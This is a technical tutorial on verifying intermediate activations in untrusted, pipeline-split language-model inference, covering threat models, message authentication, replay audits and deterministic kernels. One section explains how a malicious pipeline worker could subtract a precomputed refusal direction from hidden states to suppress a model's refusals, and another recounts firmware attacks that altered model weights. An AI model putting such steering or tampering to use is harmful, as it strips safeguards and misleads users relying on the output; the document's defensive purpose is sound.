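# Verifying the Integrity of Intermediate Activations in Untrusted Inference Pipelines

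## Hidden states and what it means for one to be correct

Activation integrity verification means checking the intermediate results that a neural network computes on machines its user does not control. Most people who use a large language model send a prompt to a provider, which runs the model and returns text. To produce that text, the provider's machines compute a long series of intermediate vectors that the user never sees. Anyone who controls one of those machines can change a vector and so change the text.

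### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which has 8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 80 in that model. Each layer has an attention part, which compares the current position with earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection, and because of it, information in the vector at layer 40 tends to remain, in some form, at layer 60.

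A hidden state, or intermediate activation, is the vector that a layer outputs for one token position. An output head converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses those scores to pick the next token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest score.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first new token. In decoding, it produces the rest one at a time, using each new token as input for the next step. Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, from every earlier position. Each layer stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Framing LLM Inference*, an online text, gives the example of a Llama-style model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes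 per number, the cache for a 4,096-token prompt takes up about 1.34 GB.

The cache matters for integrity because it preserves the effects of tampering for later tokens. If somebody alters a hidden state at token 50, the layers above compute and store altered keys and values from it, and token 500 still attends to them.

### Splitting a model across machines

Models with around 175 billion parameters need over 350 GB of accelerator memory (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*), and few single machines have that much. The usual solution over slow networks is pipeline parallelism. The operator splits the layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and gives each stage to a different worker (a machine, or the person or company running it). Worker 1 computes its layers and sends the resulting hidden states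 to worker 2, and so on. Each worker keeps the cache for its own layers (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Parallax*), so workers only have to send each other the hidden states at the stage boundaries.

In Petals, a system by Borzunov and colleagues, volunteers host the stages and the user's computer keeps only the embeddings and the output head. The messages sent during decoding are small enough for a home connection, since one hidden state of 12,288 16-bit numbers takes up 24 KiB.

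For *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a dataset of reasoning traces, Prime Intellect let anyone with a suitable GPU join a pipeline running DeepSeek-R1-0528, without a waitlist or permission. Each node sent its hidden states to the next, and the last node picked the token and returned it to the first. Commercial data centers also split models, and some run prefill and decoding on separate machines. The key-value cache then has to cross the network, as *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) explains, so an attacker could alter the cache as well as the hidden states in transit.

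Suppose five workers serve an 80-layer open-weight model, each running 16 layers. Workers 1, 2, 4 and 5 run their layers correctly and send on the results unaltered. Worker 3 runs layers 33 to 48 correctly but then adds a small vector $v$ to the hidden states before sending them to worker 4.

### Local and end-to-end integrity

What did worker 3 do wrong, exactly? Any answer needs a specification to judge the run against: the agreed weights, number format, prompt and sampling rule. Let $h_{j-1}$ be the hidden states that stage $j$ receives, and let $M_j$ be the function that its layers compute under the specification. Stage $j$ satisfies local integrity if it sends

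$$h_j = M_j(h_{j-1}),$$

up to rounding. An output that meets this condition is a faithful activation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, a protocol for inference among untrusted nodes, write the same relation with the weights made explicit, as $S_{i+1} = F_i(S_i; W_i)$.

Because each worker caches keys and values, $h_{j-1}$ has to include the hidden states for every position so far, not only the newest. Otherwise a worker could corrupt its cached keys and values, compute from them without error, and still count as correct. The condition also covers what a worker does to its output before sending it. For example, some systems round activations to fewer bits to reduce traffic, and a worker that uses such lossy compression is faithful only if the specification provides for it. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*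 (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses lossless compression instead, partly because lossy compression alters the hidden states that later stages use.

End-to-end integrity means that the final output is the one the specification yields for the client's prompt. With five stages, this is the output obtained by computing $M_5(M_4(M_3(M_2(M_1(h_0)))))$, where $h_0$ is the embedding of that prompt, and then applying the output head and the agreed sampling rule.

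One of the two conditions can easily hold without the other. In a simple example, each hidden state is a single number, each worker does one line of arithmetic, and the starting input is 2. Worker 3 tampers by adding 1 to its result.

| Worker | Rule | Honest run | Run with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | double | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | subtract 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | triple | 9 | 12 |
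| 5 | add 5 | 14 | 17 |

The output is wrong, but workers 4 and 5 made no mistake, since 12 is three times 4 and 17 is 12 plus 5. An audit of only those two workers would therefore find no error. Comparing the right-hand column with the honest run would show three workers deviating, even though only worker 3 made a mistake. To isolate worker 3, a verifier (whoever checks the run) has to compare each worker's output with what that worker should have computed from the input it received.

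*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training models across untrusted machines. A corruption in an early stage can grow as it passes through later layers and go undetected until several stages later, so the detector flags an honest worker.

The table also shows how little evidence a careful attacker leaves. If someone forges the record of an honest run by changing only worker 3's output from 3 to 4, two relations fail, because 6 minus 3 is not 4 and three times 4 is not 9. An attacker who wants only one false relation has to recompute everything downstream from the forged value. In the five-worker pipeline, workers 4 and 5 do this for the attacker, since they honestly compute on whatever they receive. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, records the values at every boundary, and counts a chunk as invalid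 if its recorded output does not follow from its recorded input. The same attack there would leave one invalid chunk, and the other 162 would pass any audit.

If every stage is locally correct, the output is correct only if the right prompt went in, every message arrived unchanged, and someone applied the sampling rule at the end. Worker 1 could add an instruction to the prompt, and all five stages would process the altered prompt correctly. The last worker could also tamper with sampling. Prime Intellect reported that its first verification scheme, which covered the computation up to the last hidden state, could not detect changes in how the last worker sampled the token.

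A correct output doesn't guarantee correct hidden states either. If $v$ is too small to change which token is selected, the client gets the right text even though a worker cheated. Prime Intellect's later scheme tolerates this. It treats a correct final output as evidence that every stage ran correctly, and replays the stages one by one only when the output fails. This is a sensible way to decide whom to pay, but it doesn't prove that nobody tampered.

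### Four properties that are easy to mistake for integrity

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes splitting a model between a trusted local device and an untrusted cloud server to protect privacy. This split may reveal little of the user's text to the server, but the server may still return incorrect hidden states.

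Authenticity means that a message comes from the party it appears to come from. Digital signatures provide authenticity because only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature with it, and anyone can check the signature. But worker 3 can still use its own key to produce a valid signature on an incorrect hidden state, such as $h_3 + v$.

Freshness means that a message belongs to the current step and is not a copy of an older one. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe a "delay attack", in which a worker submits its values from an earlier step. The replayed hidden state was correct at that earlier step, and if its signature covers only the vector, the signature still verifies. In VeriLLM, the signed data include the request, the stage and the token's index, so a vector from token 12 cannot pass as the vector for token 13.

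The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines availability as the property of "being accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized entity". If worker 3 shuts down, the pipeline loses availability but not integrity. Petals handles this case well. The client stores the inputs it has sent to each stage, and when a server disconnects, it sends them to a replacement, which rebuilds the lost cache. A server that stays online but returns wrong numbers doesn't trigger this recovery.

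### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most of the checking methods rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. Changing one bit of a hidden state changes its hash completely. A commitment is a short value that binds its owner to some data, which the owner can reveal later but cannot replace. The simplest way to commit to data is to publish its hash.

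A Merkle tree lets its owner commit to a list and later reveal individual items from it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner hashes each item, then hashes the hashes together in groups, and repeats until a single value remains, called the root. To prove that a number was in the list, the owner reveals it along with the neighboring hashes on the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from these. With groups of two, revealing one number from a hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes 13 neighboring hashes, or 416 bytes. In VeriLLM, every worker builds a tree over its output at every token and signs the root.

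None of this shows that the activations are correct. Petals lets the client and the next server compare hashes of the activations they received, which establishes that both got the same vector. But the hashes also match if worker 3 sends $h_3 + v$ to both of them. Lim and Yong likewise note that their recorded boundaries can be fully consistent with each other and still contain values that no honest run would produce. A commitment only prevents worker 3 from sending one vector to worker 4 and later showing the verifier another.

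### Why honest machines disagree

The definition includes the words "up to rounding" because two honest workers with the same weights and input will often produce slightly different hidden states. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only steps of 1/128, about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first therefore gives about 1.0078, while adding either of them to 1 first gives exactly 1.

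- Add the two small numbers first and the sum is 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point to the next step, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
- Add 0.0016 to 1 first and the result, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1.

Each number in a hidden state comes from sums with thousands of terms, and the software picks the order of addition for speed. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a tuning program choose the fastest method for nine typical matrix multiplications on three kinds of Nvidia GPU. The program chose the same method for all three GPUs in only three of the nine cases. Even on one machine, the order can change with the number of requests processed together. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay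 by the AI company Thinking Machines, this is the main reason the same service gives varying answers to the same question.

The differences are small but affect nearly all of the output. Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix shapes on three GPUs, using a standard Nvidia library at 32-bit precision, and found none for which all three GPUs produced bit-identical results. Where two GPUs' results differed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers were different, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Rounding noise in BF16 is about ten thousand times larger.

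Such noise occasionally changes the generated text. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run preferred the token "know" by almost six percentage points, while another run of the same model on the same question preferred "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. After one such flip, the two texts diverge. A text that differs from the verifier's own is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a verifier that compares hashes of hidden states will wrongly flag honest workers unless all of them use deterministic kernels, which are routines that fix the order of every addition. Without those, the verifier has to pick a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and accept any output with $\lVert h_j - M_j(h_{j-1}) \rVert \le \varepsilon$.

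### What a small vector can do

Worker 3 chooses the direction of $v$, whereas nobody chooses the direction of a rounding error. Some directions in a model's hidden states have a known effect on its behavior, and the best-known example concerns refusals. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes averaging the hidden states at some layer over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then taking the difference. Subtracting that difference from the hidden states during inference reliably suppresses refusals across varied inputs.

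With open weights, worker 3 can compute the difference in advance on its own hardware and use its negative as $v$. The residual connections carry the change to later layers, so workers 4 and 5 do their own computations correctly but start from hidden states in which the refusal signal is weaker than it should be. The attack takes 8,192 extra additions per token, on top of the billions of operations that 16 layers of a model this size require. Worker 3 still does all the work it was paid to do, so cheating saves it no money.

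Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to manipulate in this way. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports tests on 100 harmful instructions that such models had refused, and finds that refusal depends on the written chain of thought as well as on the hidden states. When the chain of thought was held fixed, the model partly resisted the shift. It resisted less when it rewrote its reasoning under the altered hidden states. The second case applies to worker 3, which handles every token of the reasoning as the model produces it.

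## Who could alter a hidden state, and what a check must achieve

Worker 3 could add $v$ to a hidden state, but so could someone with access to the network between workers 3 and 4, or the administrator of either machine. These parties see different data and hold different keys, so a defense that stops one may do nothing against another.

### The attackers

The table shows what each attacker can do if no defenses are in place. Forging means producing a message or record that appears to come from someone else, or from a run that never happened.

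| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network between stages | Hidden states and cache entries in transit | The same | Messages from any worker |
| Another tenant on the same hardware | Usually nothing directly | Some bits in neighboring memory | Nothing |
| One malicious worker | The inputs to its stage, its weights and its cache | Its cache and its output | Nothing in another worker's name |
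| The host's administrator | Everything in the machine's memory, including keys | The same | Anything that machine could sign |
| Compromised firmware or serving code | Often everything in memory | Often the same | Anything that machine could sign |
| A provider who runs every stage | The prompt, all hidden states and the output | All of these, and the model itself | A complete record of a run |
| A fault or bug | Nothing | Whatever it happens to affect | Nothing |

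The network attacker doesn't need access to any machine. With an open-weight model, this attacker can compute $v$ in advance, wait for the 16 KiB message that carries a token's hidden state, and add $v$ to that state in transit. The attacker may also be part of the system, like the dishonest scheduler that Wang and colleagues allow for. The scheduler assigns work in their network and relays messages, which it might alter or withhold.

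Isolation normally keeps tenants, the customers who rent parts of the same machine, out of each other's memory. The Rowhammer attack can still change another tenant's memory by reading certain rows so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. Hidden states are a poor target because each is in memory only briefly and the attacker has little control over which bits change. Weights are a better target because they stay in memory as long as the server runs, and a flipped bit in one weight can alter the hidden states of every request that uses it.

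A former tenant can also be a threat. In 2019, Eclypsium, a hardware and firmware security company, discovered an attack in which a tenant plants malicious code in a server's management firmware, where it remains when the next tenant starts using the server.

If a worker's operator rents the machine, someone else administers it. That administrator can copy the worker's secret keys from memory and use them to sign altered hidden states. From outside, this looks exactly like a dishonest operator. A check that traces an error to a particular worker therefore identifies the machine but not who tampered with it.

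A provider who runs all five stages has the most freedom to alter a hidden state, because the client sees only the prompt and the output text. The provider also has the hardware to recompute everything downstream of a forged value.

### Attacks through firmware

A modern server contains several smaller computers. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to control the machine remotely. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 systems rely on BMCs, warns that they often run outside traditional security monitoring. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and encryption from the main processor. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes bypassing the startup protections of an NVIDIA DPU, installing malicious code on it, and then attacking the host by direct memory access, which lets a device read and write the host's memory without involving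 the host's processor.

On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such an attack could do to a language model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as joint work with NVIDIA. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. A Taiwanese news article, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), reports a second case in which the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

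This account comes from a vendor that sells protection against the threat it describes. But *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that two independent hardware-security experts examined the findings for CNN and judged them credible. The attack's preconditions are also demanding, since the attacker needs access to the DPU or BMC and certain protections have to be off. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this route, which is compatible with Eclypsium's position that the protections work only as well as operators configure them.

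The demonstration changed weights, not hidden states, but an attacker who can write to any part of memory can change both. The demonstration also shows the limits of checking a model when it loads, because an operator can hash the weights file, get the right value, and still end up running altered weights. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's description of an "integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded and the runtime state". A verifier who compares hidden states might notice the change, because a worker with altered weights no longer outputs $M_j(h_{j-1})$.

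### Deviations in ordinary service

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying inference, describes two incidents from 2025 that involve no known attacker. One concerns Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that many other companies host. Moonshot evaluated these providers and found that some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation.

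The percentages come from coarse statistics about tool calls, which are the model's requests to run an outside program such as a search. They don't mean that a third of the tokens were wrong, and they don't show the cause. A provider might have lowered the numerical precision to save money, or its tool-call code might have had a bug.

The second incident was a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors. The bug went undetected for weeks, although Anthropic controlled the service and had good reason to want it to work. Karvonen and colleagues describe the fault as being in the choice of tokens, so a check that covered only hidden states could have passed every affected run.

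### Cost-cutting and targeted tampering

One reason a provider might deviate on purpose is to cut costs by running a cheaper computation than it promised. According to Wang and colleagues, it could run a smaller model or a quantized one (which stores each weight in fewer bits), stop early, or send cached or invented hidden states. Cheating on one request saves very little, so the provider has to cheat on many.

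Targeted tampering is a change meant to alter the model's output. The attacker may want to alter only one answer to one client, and can behave correctly the rest of the time.

This makes a large difference to statistical detection. Suppose a verifier scores each token by how far it departs from the reference, and that in honest runs the score varies randomly around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is independent across tokens, the average score over $n$ tokens has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

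A cost-cutting provider shifts every score by some amount $d$, so the average also shifts by $d$, which is $d\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ times the noise that remains after averaging. An attacker who shifts a single token's score by $D$ shifts the average by only $D/n$, which is $D/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$ times that noise. The table uses $d = 0.1\sigma$ and $D = 3\sigma$, so the attacker shifts that one token's score thirty times as far as the provider shifts each score.

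| Tokens averaged | Cost-cutting on every token | Tampering with one token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 times the noise | 0.17 times the noise |
| 10,000 | 10 times the noise | 0.03 times the noise |

More data exposes the cost-cutter and hides the tamperer.

Karvonen and colleagues average in this way because a single token typically carries too little signal. One of their methods compares the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would have picked, and it detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. They also tested a key-value cache stored at lower precision, a wrong random seed, a slightly higher sampling temperature (which makes token choice more random) and simulated bugs. These are mostly systematic changes that leave traces throughout a provider's output. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a verifier need not check every generation because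 systematic problems will appear consistently in a random sample.

The verifier could look for the largest score instead of the average. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to rare, large deviations, and report modest gains in cases such as rare bugs. This helps against a careless attacker, but a careful one can try to choose $v$ so that no single score stands out. The verifier also still has to check the right request.

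Tests on quantized models still show whether a check can detect errors of the size quantization adds, which are untargeted and spread throughout the model. A check that detects them may well detect a crude steering vector too, if it examines the affected token. But these tests don't measure how small a well-chosen $v$ can be and still change the answer, and a claim to stop targeted tampering depends on that. Tests on swapped models are even less informative, because another model's hidden states usually differ from the expected ones by far more than an attacker needs.

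### Protecting the traffic between stages

The network attacker is the easiest to stop. Two neighboring workers agree on a secret key, and the sender attaches to each message a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag from the received message and discards the message if the two tags differ.

Take the arithmetic pipeline from the previous section, where an honest worker 3 sends the number 3 to worker 4. Suppose they share two random secret numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 100, which they use for one message only. The tag for a message $m$ is

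$$t = (a m + b) \bmod 101,$$

the remainder after dividing by 101. With $a = 17$ and $b = 42$, the tag for 3 is 93.

An attacker on the network sees the 3 and the 93 and wants to deliver a 4 instead. The correct tag for 4 is $93 + a$, which is 110, or 9 modulo 101. But the attacker doesn't know $a$ and can't work it out from the intercepted message, because for each of the 101 possible values of $a$, exactly one $b$ yields 93. The attacker can only guess the tag, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

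The same idea works for a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a batch of hidden states). The sender cuts the data into blocks $m_1, \dots, m_n$, treats each block as a large number, and computes

$$t = \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i a^i\Big) \bmod p$$

for a large prime $p$. If the attacker substitutes different data and a new tag, the receiver accepts only if $a$ happens to solve a polynomial equation of degree at most $n$. Such an equation has at most $n$ solutions, so the forgery succeeds with probability at most $n/p$. A hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers makes 1,024 blocks of 16 bytes. With $p$ around $2^{130}$, the probability is at most about $2^{-120}$, whether the attacker replaces the whole vector or flips one bit.

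The receiver only checks that the bytes it received are the bytes the sender tagged. It doesn't recompute the hidden state, so it needs no tolerance for rounding differences. A plain hash would be useless in place of the MAC, because computing a hash takes no secret and the attacker could replace the hash along with the vector.

Encryption without an authentication tag doesn't protect integrity either. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit after decryption. The first bit of a BF16 number is its sign, so an attacker who can't read the hidden state could still turn 0.5 into −0.5.

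Authenticated encryption, which includes a tag, prevents this. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, uses it and also numbers its messages, so a replayed hidden state from an earlier step fails the check. The attacker can still block messages, but that harms only availability. One modern processor core can perform authenticated encryption at 3 GB per second. At that rate, a single token's hidden state takes only about 5 microseconds, while the 1.34 GB key-value cache from the earlier example would take almost half a second.

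Common serving software doesn't necessarily do any of this. vLLM is a widely used open-source serving program, and its *Security* guide for version 0.10.2 describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default", including traffic between pipeline stages and transfers of key-value caches. PyTorch, the library that handles some of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere, and leaves out authorization for speed. The guide advises operators to put the machines on an isolated network. This is reasonable inside one company's data center, but it doesn't work when the stages belong to strangers on the internet, who would have to add an encrypted connection themselves.

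Isolation can also fail by accident. A vLLM component for transferring caches was meant only for private networks, but PyTorch made it listen on every network interface, whatever address the operator had specified. According to NIST's vulnerability database, this affected only certain setups with vLLM's V0 engine. In those setups, an attacker could take control of the server by sending the component malicious data, according to OSV's vulnerability record *PYSEC-2026-567*. An attacker on the network would then control one of the endpoints and its keys.

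The tags, like signatures, do not protect against a malicious endpoint. Worker 3 can compute a correct tag for $h_3 + v$ as easily as for $h_3$, because the tag does not depend on $M_3$. An administrator or malicious firmware with access to worker 3's memory can do the same. If the DPU performs the encryption, a compromised DPU can alter hidden states before encrypting them.

A MAC can't settle a dispute either. Worker 4 holds the same key as worker 3, so it could have invented the message and the tag itself. To prove to an outsider what worker 3 sent, worker 4 needs worker 3's digital signature.

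### What a check has to achieve

Stopping the other attackers requires a check on the computation itself, and that check should accept honest work. A check has completeness if it accepts an honest run with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, for some small $\alpha$. A check that required identical text would fall far short of this standard. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one large model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different outputs.

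Even a small false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is a problem when tampering is rare. If a service handles a million requests and $\alpha$ is 1%, the check raises about 10,000 false alarms. If an attacker tampered with one of those requests and the check is certain to detect it, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real, and someone has to find it among the false ones.

Soundness is the corresponding property for wrong runs. A check is sound if it accepts any wrong output with probability at most some small $\beta$, however the attacker chose that output. This is much stronger than a good detection rate. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using runs from trusted hardware and measure how well it separates honest runs from particular deviations. Their results hold for the deviations they tried, while a soundness guarantee would also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the check allows a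 tolerance, soundness applies only to outputs outside it and does not rule out a harmful $v$ within it.

The verifier is a possible weak point too. Wang and colleagues consider verifiers who skip the recomputation and report that all is well, or who collude with the worker. They also consider attackers who use message patterns and timing to guess which jobs are checks, and cheat only on the others. Their design makes this harder by using the same message formats for checks and other jobs.

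Attribution means naming the worker that caused a deviation. To do this, the verifier needs evidence of each worker's input and output that the worker can't deny. Wang and colleagues use signed Merkle roots to provide it. Worker 4 can refuse a vector that lacks worker 3's valid signature, and worker 3 can't later deny producing a vector that has one.

Some defenses prevent tampering from taking effect, as when a receiver discards a message with an invalid authentication tag. Others detect tampering afterwards and rely on a penalty to deter it. If cheating gains $g$, the chance of detection is $q$ and the penalty is $P$, an attacker motivated only by money profits on average when $g > qP$. If a provider saves a tenth of a cent per request by cheating and risks a $100 deposit, detecting one cheat in 100,000 removes the average profit. But an attacker who gains $10,000 from one altered answer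 would profit even if detection were certain and the same deposit were lost.

The last requirement is that the check finish before anyone uses the output. This hardly matters for billing disputes, but an alarm the next morning does little for the patient with chest pain. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could lead a model to weaken certificate validation or select an unsafe dependency when it writes code. If the check finishes after that code is in use, somebody has to find and remove it. Chatbots usually display each token as soon as the model produces it, so either the check must keep pace with generation or the provider must hold the text back until the check is done.

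## Running the computation again and comparing

The most direct way to check a hidden state is to compute it again and compare the results. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do this, so the method works best for open-weight models. If the weights are secret, only the provider and those it trusts can repeat the run.

### Copies and votes

In the simplest scheme, two workers run the same stage on the same input. Suppose the operator of the five-worker pipeline adds a worker 3b, which also runs layers 33 to 48 on the hidden states from worker 2. If worker 3 sends $h_3 + v$ and worker 3b sends $h_3$, the mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which one. If both add the same $v$, their outputs match and the comparison doesn't detect the change, so the scheme works only if at least one of the two is honest.

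With three workers running the same stage, the operator can accept any result that two of them agree on and identify the worker that deviated. This triples the computation, and at least two of the three workers have to be honest. An honest majority in the whole network doesn't guarantee that. If 30 of 100 workers are dishonest and the operator draws three at random, dishonest workers have the majority in 21% of draws. With five workers per stage, they still have it in 16%.

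The copies also have to be independent. If all three run in one data center, a single administrator or firmware attack could change them all in the same way.

Alternatively, a verifier whom the client trusts can re-run a random share of requests. Workers gain nothing by colluding with each other, because the verifier compares their results with its own. The scheme assumes that the verifier is honest and that workers can't tell which requests it will check.

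### Why checking a reply costs less than generating it

During decoding, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory for every new token and does little arithmetic with them each time. A verifier already has the finished reply, so it can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single prefill pass and obtain the hidden states for every position. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, these are the hidden states that generation should have produced, up to rounding.

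Prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decoding, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The speedup depends on how many tokens the GPU handles at once. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that replay on an 8-billion-parameter model took as much as 0.75 milliseconds per token in small passes and 0.05 milliseconds per token in passes of 512 tokens.

A matching prefill pass shows that the hidden states are correct for the text, but not that the promised model generated it. Wang and colleagues describe a provider that generates the reply with a small model and then runs the promised model over it once. This produces correct hidden states for text the promised model would not have generated. The verifier therefore also has to check that each token is the one the promised model's scores and the sampling rule would have selected. This is simple with greedy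 decoding, but with random sampling both sides need the same random seed.

### Audit arithmetic

Suppose the verifier audits each request with probability 1%, and an audit always detects an altered request. A provider that alters $n$ requests goes undetected with probability $0.99^n$, so the verifier catches it with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Altered requests | Chance of at least one detection |
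|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

If a verifier reruns a random 1% of requests, it has about a 95% chance of rerunning at least one in every 300. A provider that runs a cheaper model all day is therefore likely to be checked soon, but an attacker who alters a single answer has a 99% chance of avoiding a check on that answer.

The same formula gives the number of samples a verifier needs. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) shows that if a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, a verifier who checks 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of catching it, whether the provider handles a million requests or a billion. Cankaya estimates that re-running that many replies of typical length every day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about three server processors. Imitating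 a GPU's rounding on those processors would raise the number to 30 or more, which is still very little compared with the workload being audited.

But if the provider altered only one request in a million, the same 3,200 samples would have a 0.32% chance of catching it. To be 95% sure of catching a single altered request, a verifier has to audit 95% of all requests. It makes more sense for a client who knows which answers matter, such as medical advice or production code, to have all of those re-run and the rest audited at random.

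Random audits also have to be unpredictable. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market for inference in which a new public random number appears only after the worker has delivered its result and a signed receipt. Anyone can then hash the receipt together with that number and treat the hash as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the agreed audit rate, the job goes to an auditor. The worker therefore can't know at delivery whether the job will be audited, and the operator can't secretly exempt a worker it favors.

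### Making honest runs match exactly

If honest runs match bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance for rounding and only has to compare two hashes. It can then detect any change to an audited hidden state, however small.

Ordinary servers are far from this, as the 80 different outputs in the previous section showed. In that experiment, Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

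A GPU gives the same bits every time it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. Outputs can still differ between runs because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes. With 1,000 cached positions, for example, the software might sum them in four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another, so the rounding differs.

A batch-invariant kernel always splits a request's sums in the same way, whatever else is in the batch. For example, it might split a sum over 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 replies in the Feynman experiment were identical.

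This slows inference because the software can no longer pick the fastest split for each batch. In a small test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular serving program, reduced throughput by 24 to 36%. In another of their tests, a batch of 11 requests slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415 because one of them needed determinism.

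Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate quickly and then corrects the result:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its normal, fast kernels.
2. It replays those tokens in a pass of fixed size, so the sums always split in the same way.
3. If the replay selects the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
4. If not, the server keeps the tokens up to the last match, adds the replay's own next token, discards the rest and resumes from there.

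The server also replaces the key-value cache from the fast run with the one from the replay, since small differences left in the cache could change later tokens. More than half of requests needed no correction. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second. The replay makes honest runs repeatable, but it happens on the provider's own machine, so someone else still has to repeat the run to check that the provider was honest.

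Deterministic inference became much faster in November 2026. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result mainly because the serving program uses the batch size to choose which kernel to run and with what settings. Detent fixes the few values that this choice depends on and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. On two models spread over four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

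The tuning has to fit the traffic, though. In the worst case, long documents took more than four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

Other recent systems fix the batch rather than the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size and layout the same across the runs being compared. DeepSeek instead built batch-invariant kernels for its own model and reports minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But batch invariance is easy to lose. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, a study of GPU kernels written by AI agents, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested 83 released kernels and found that 19 were not batch-invariant.

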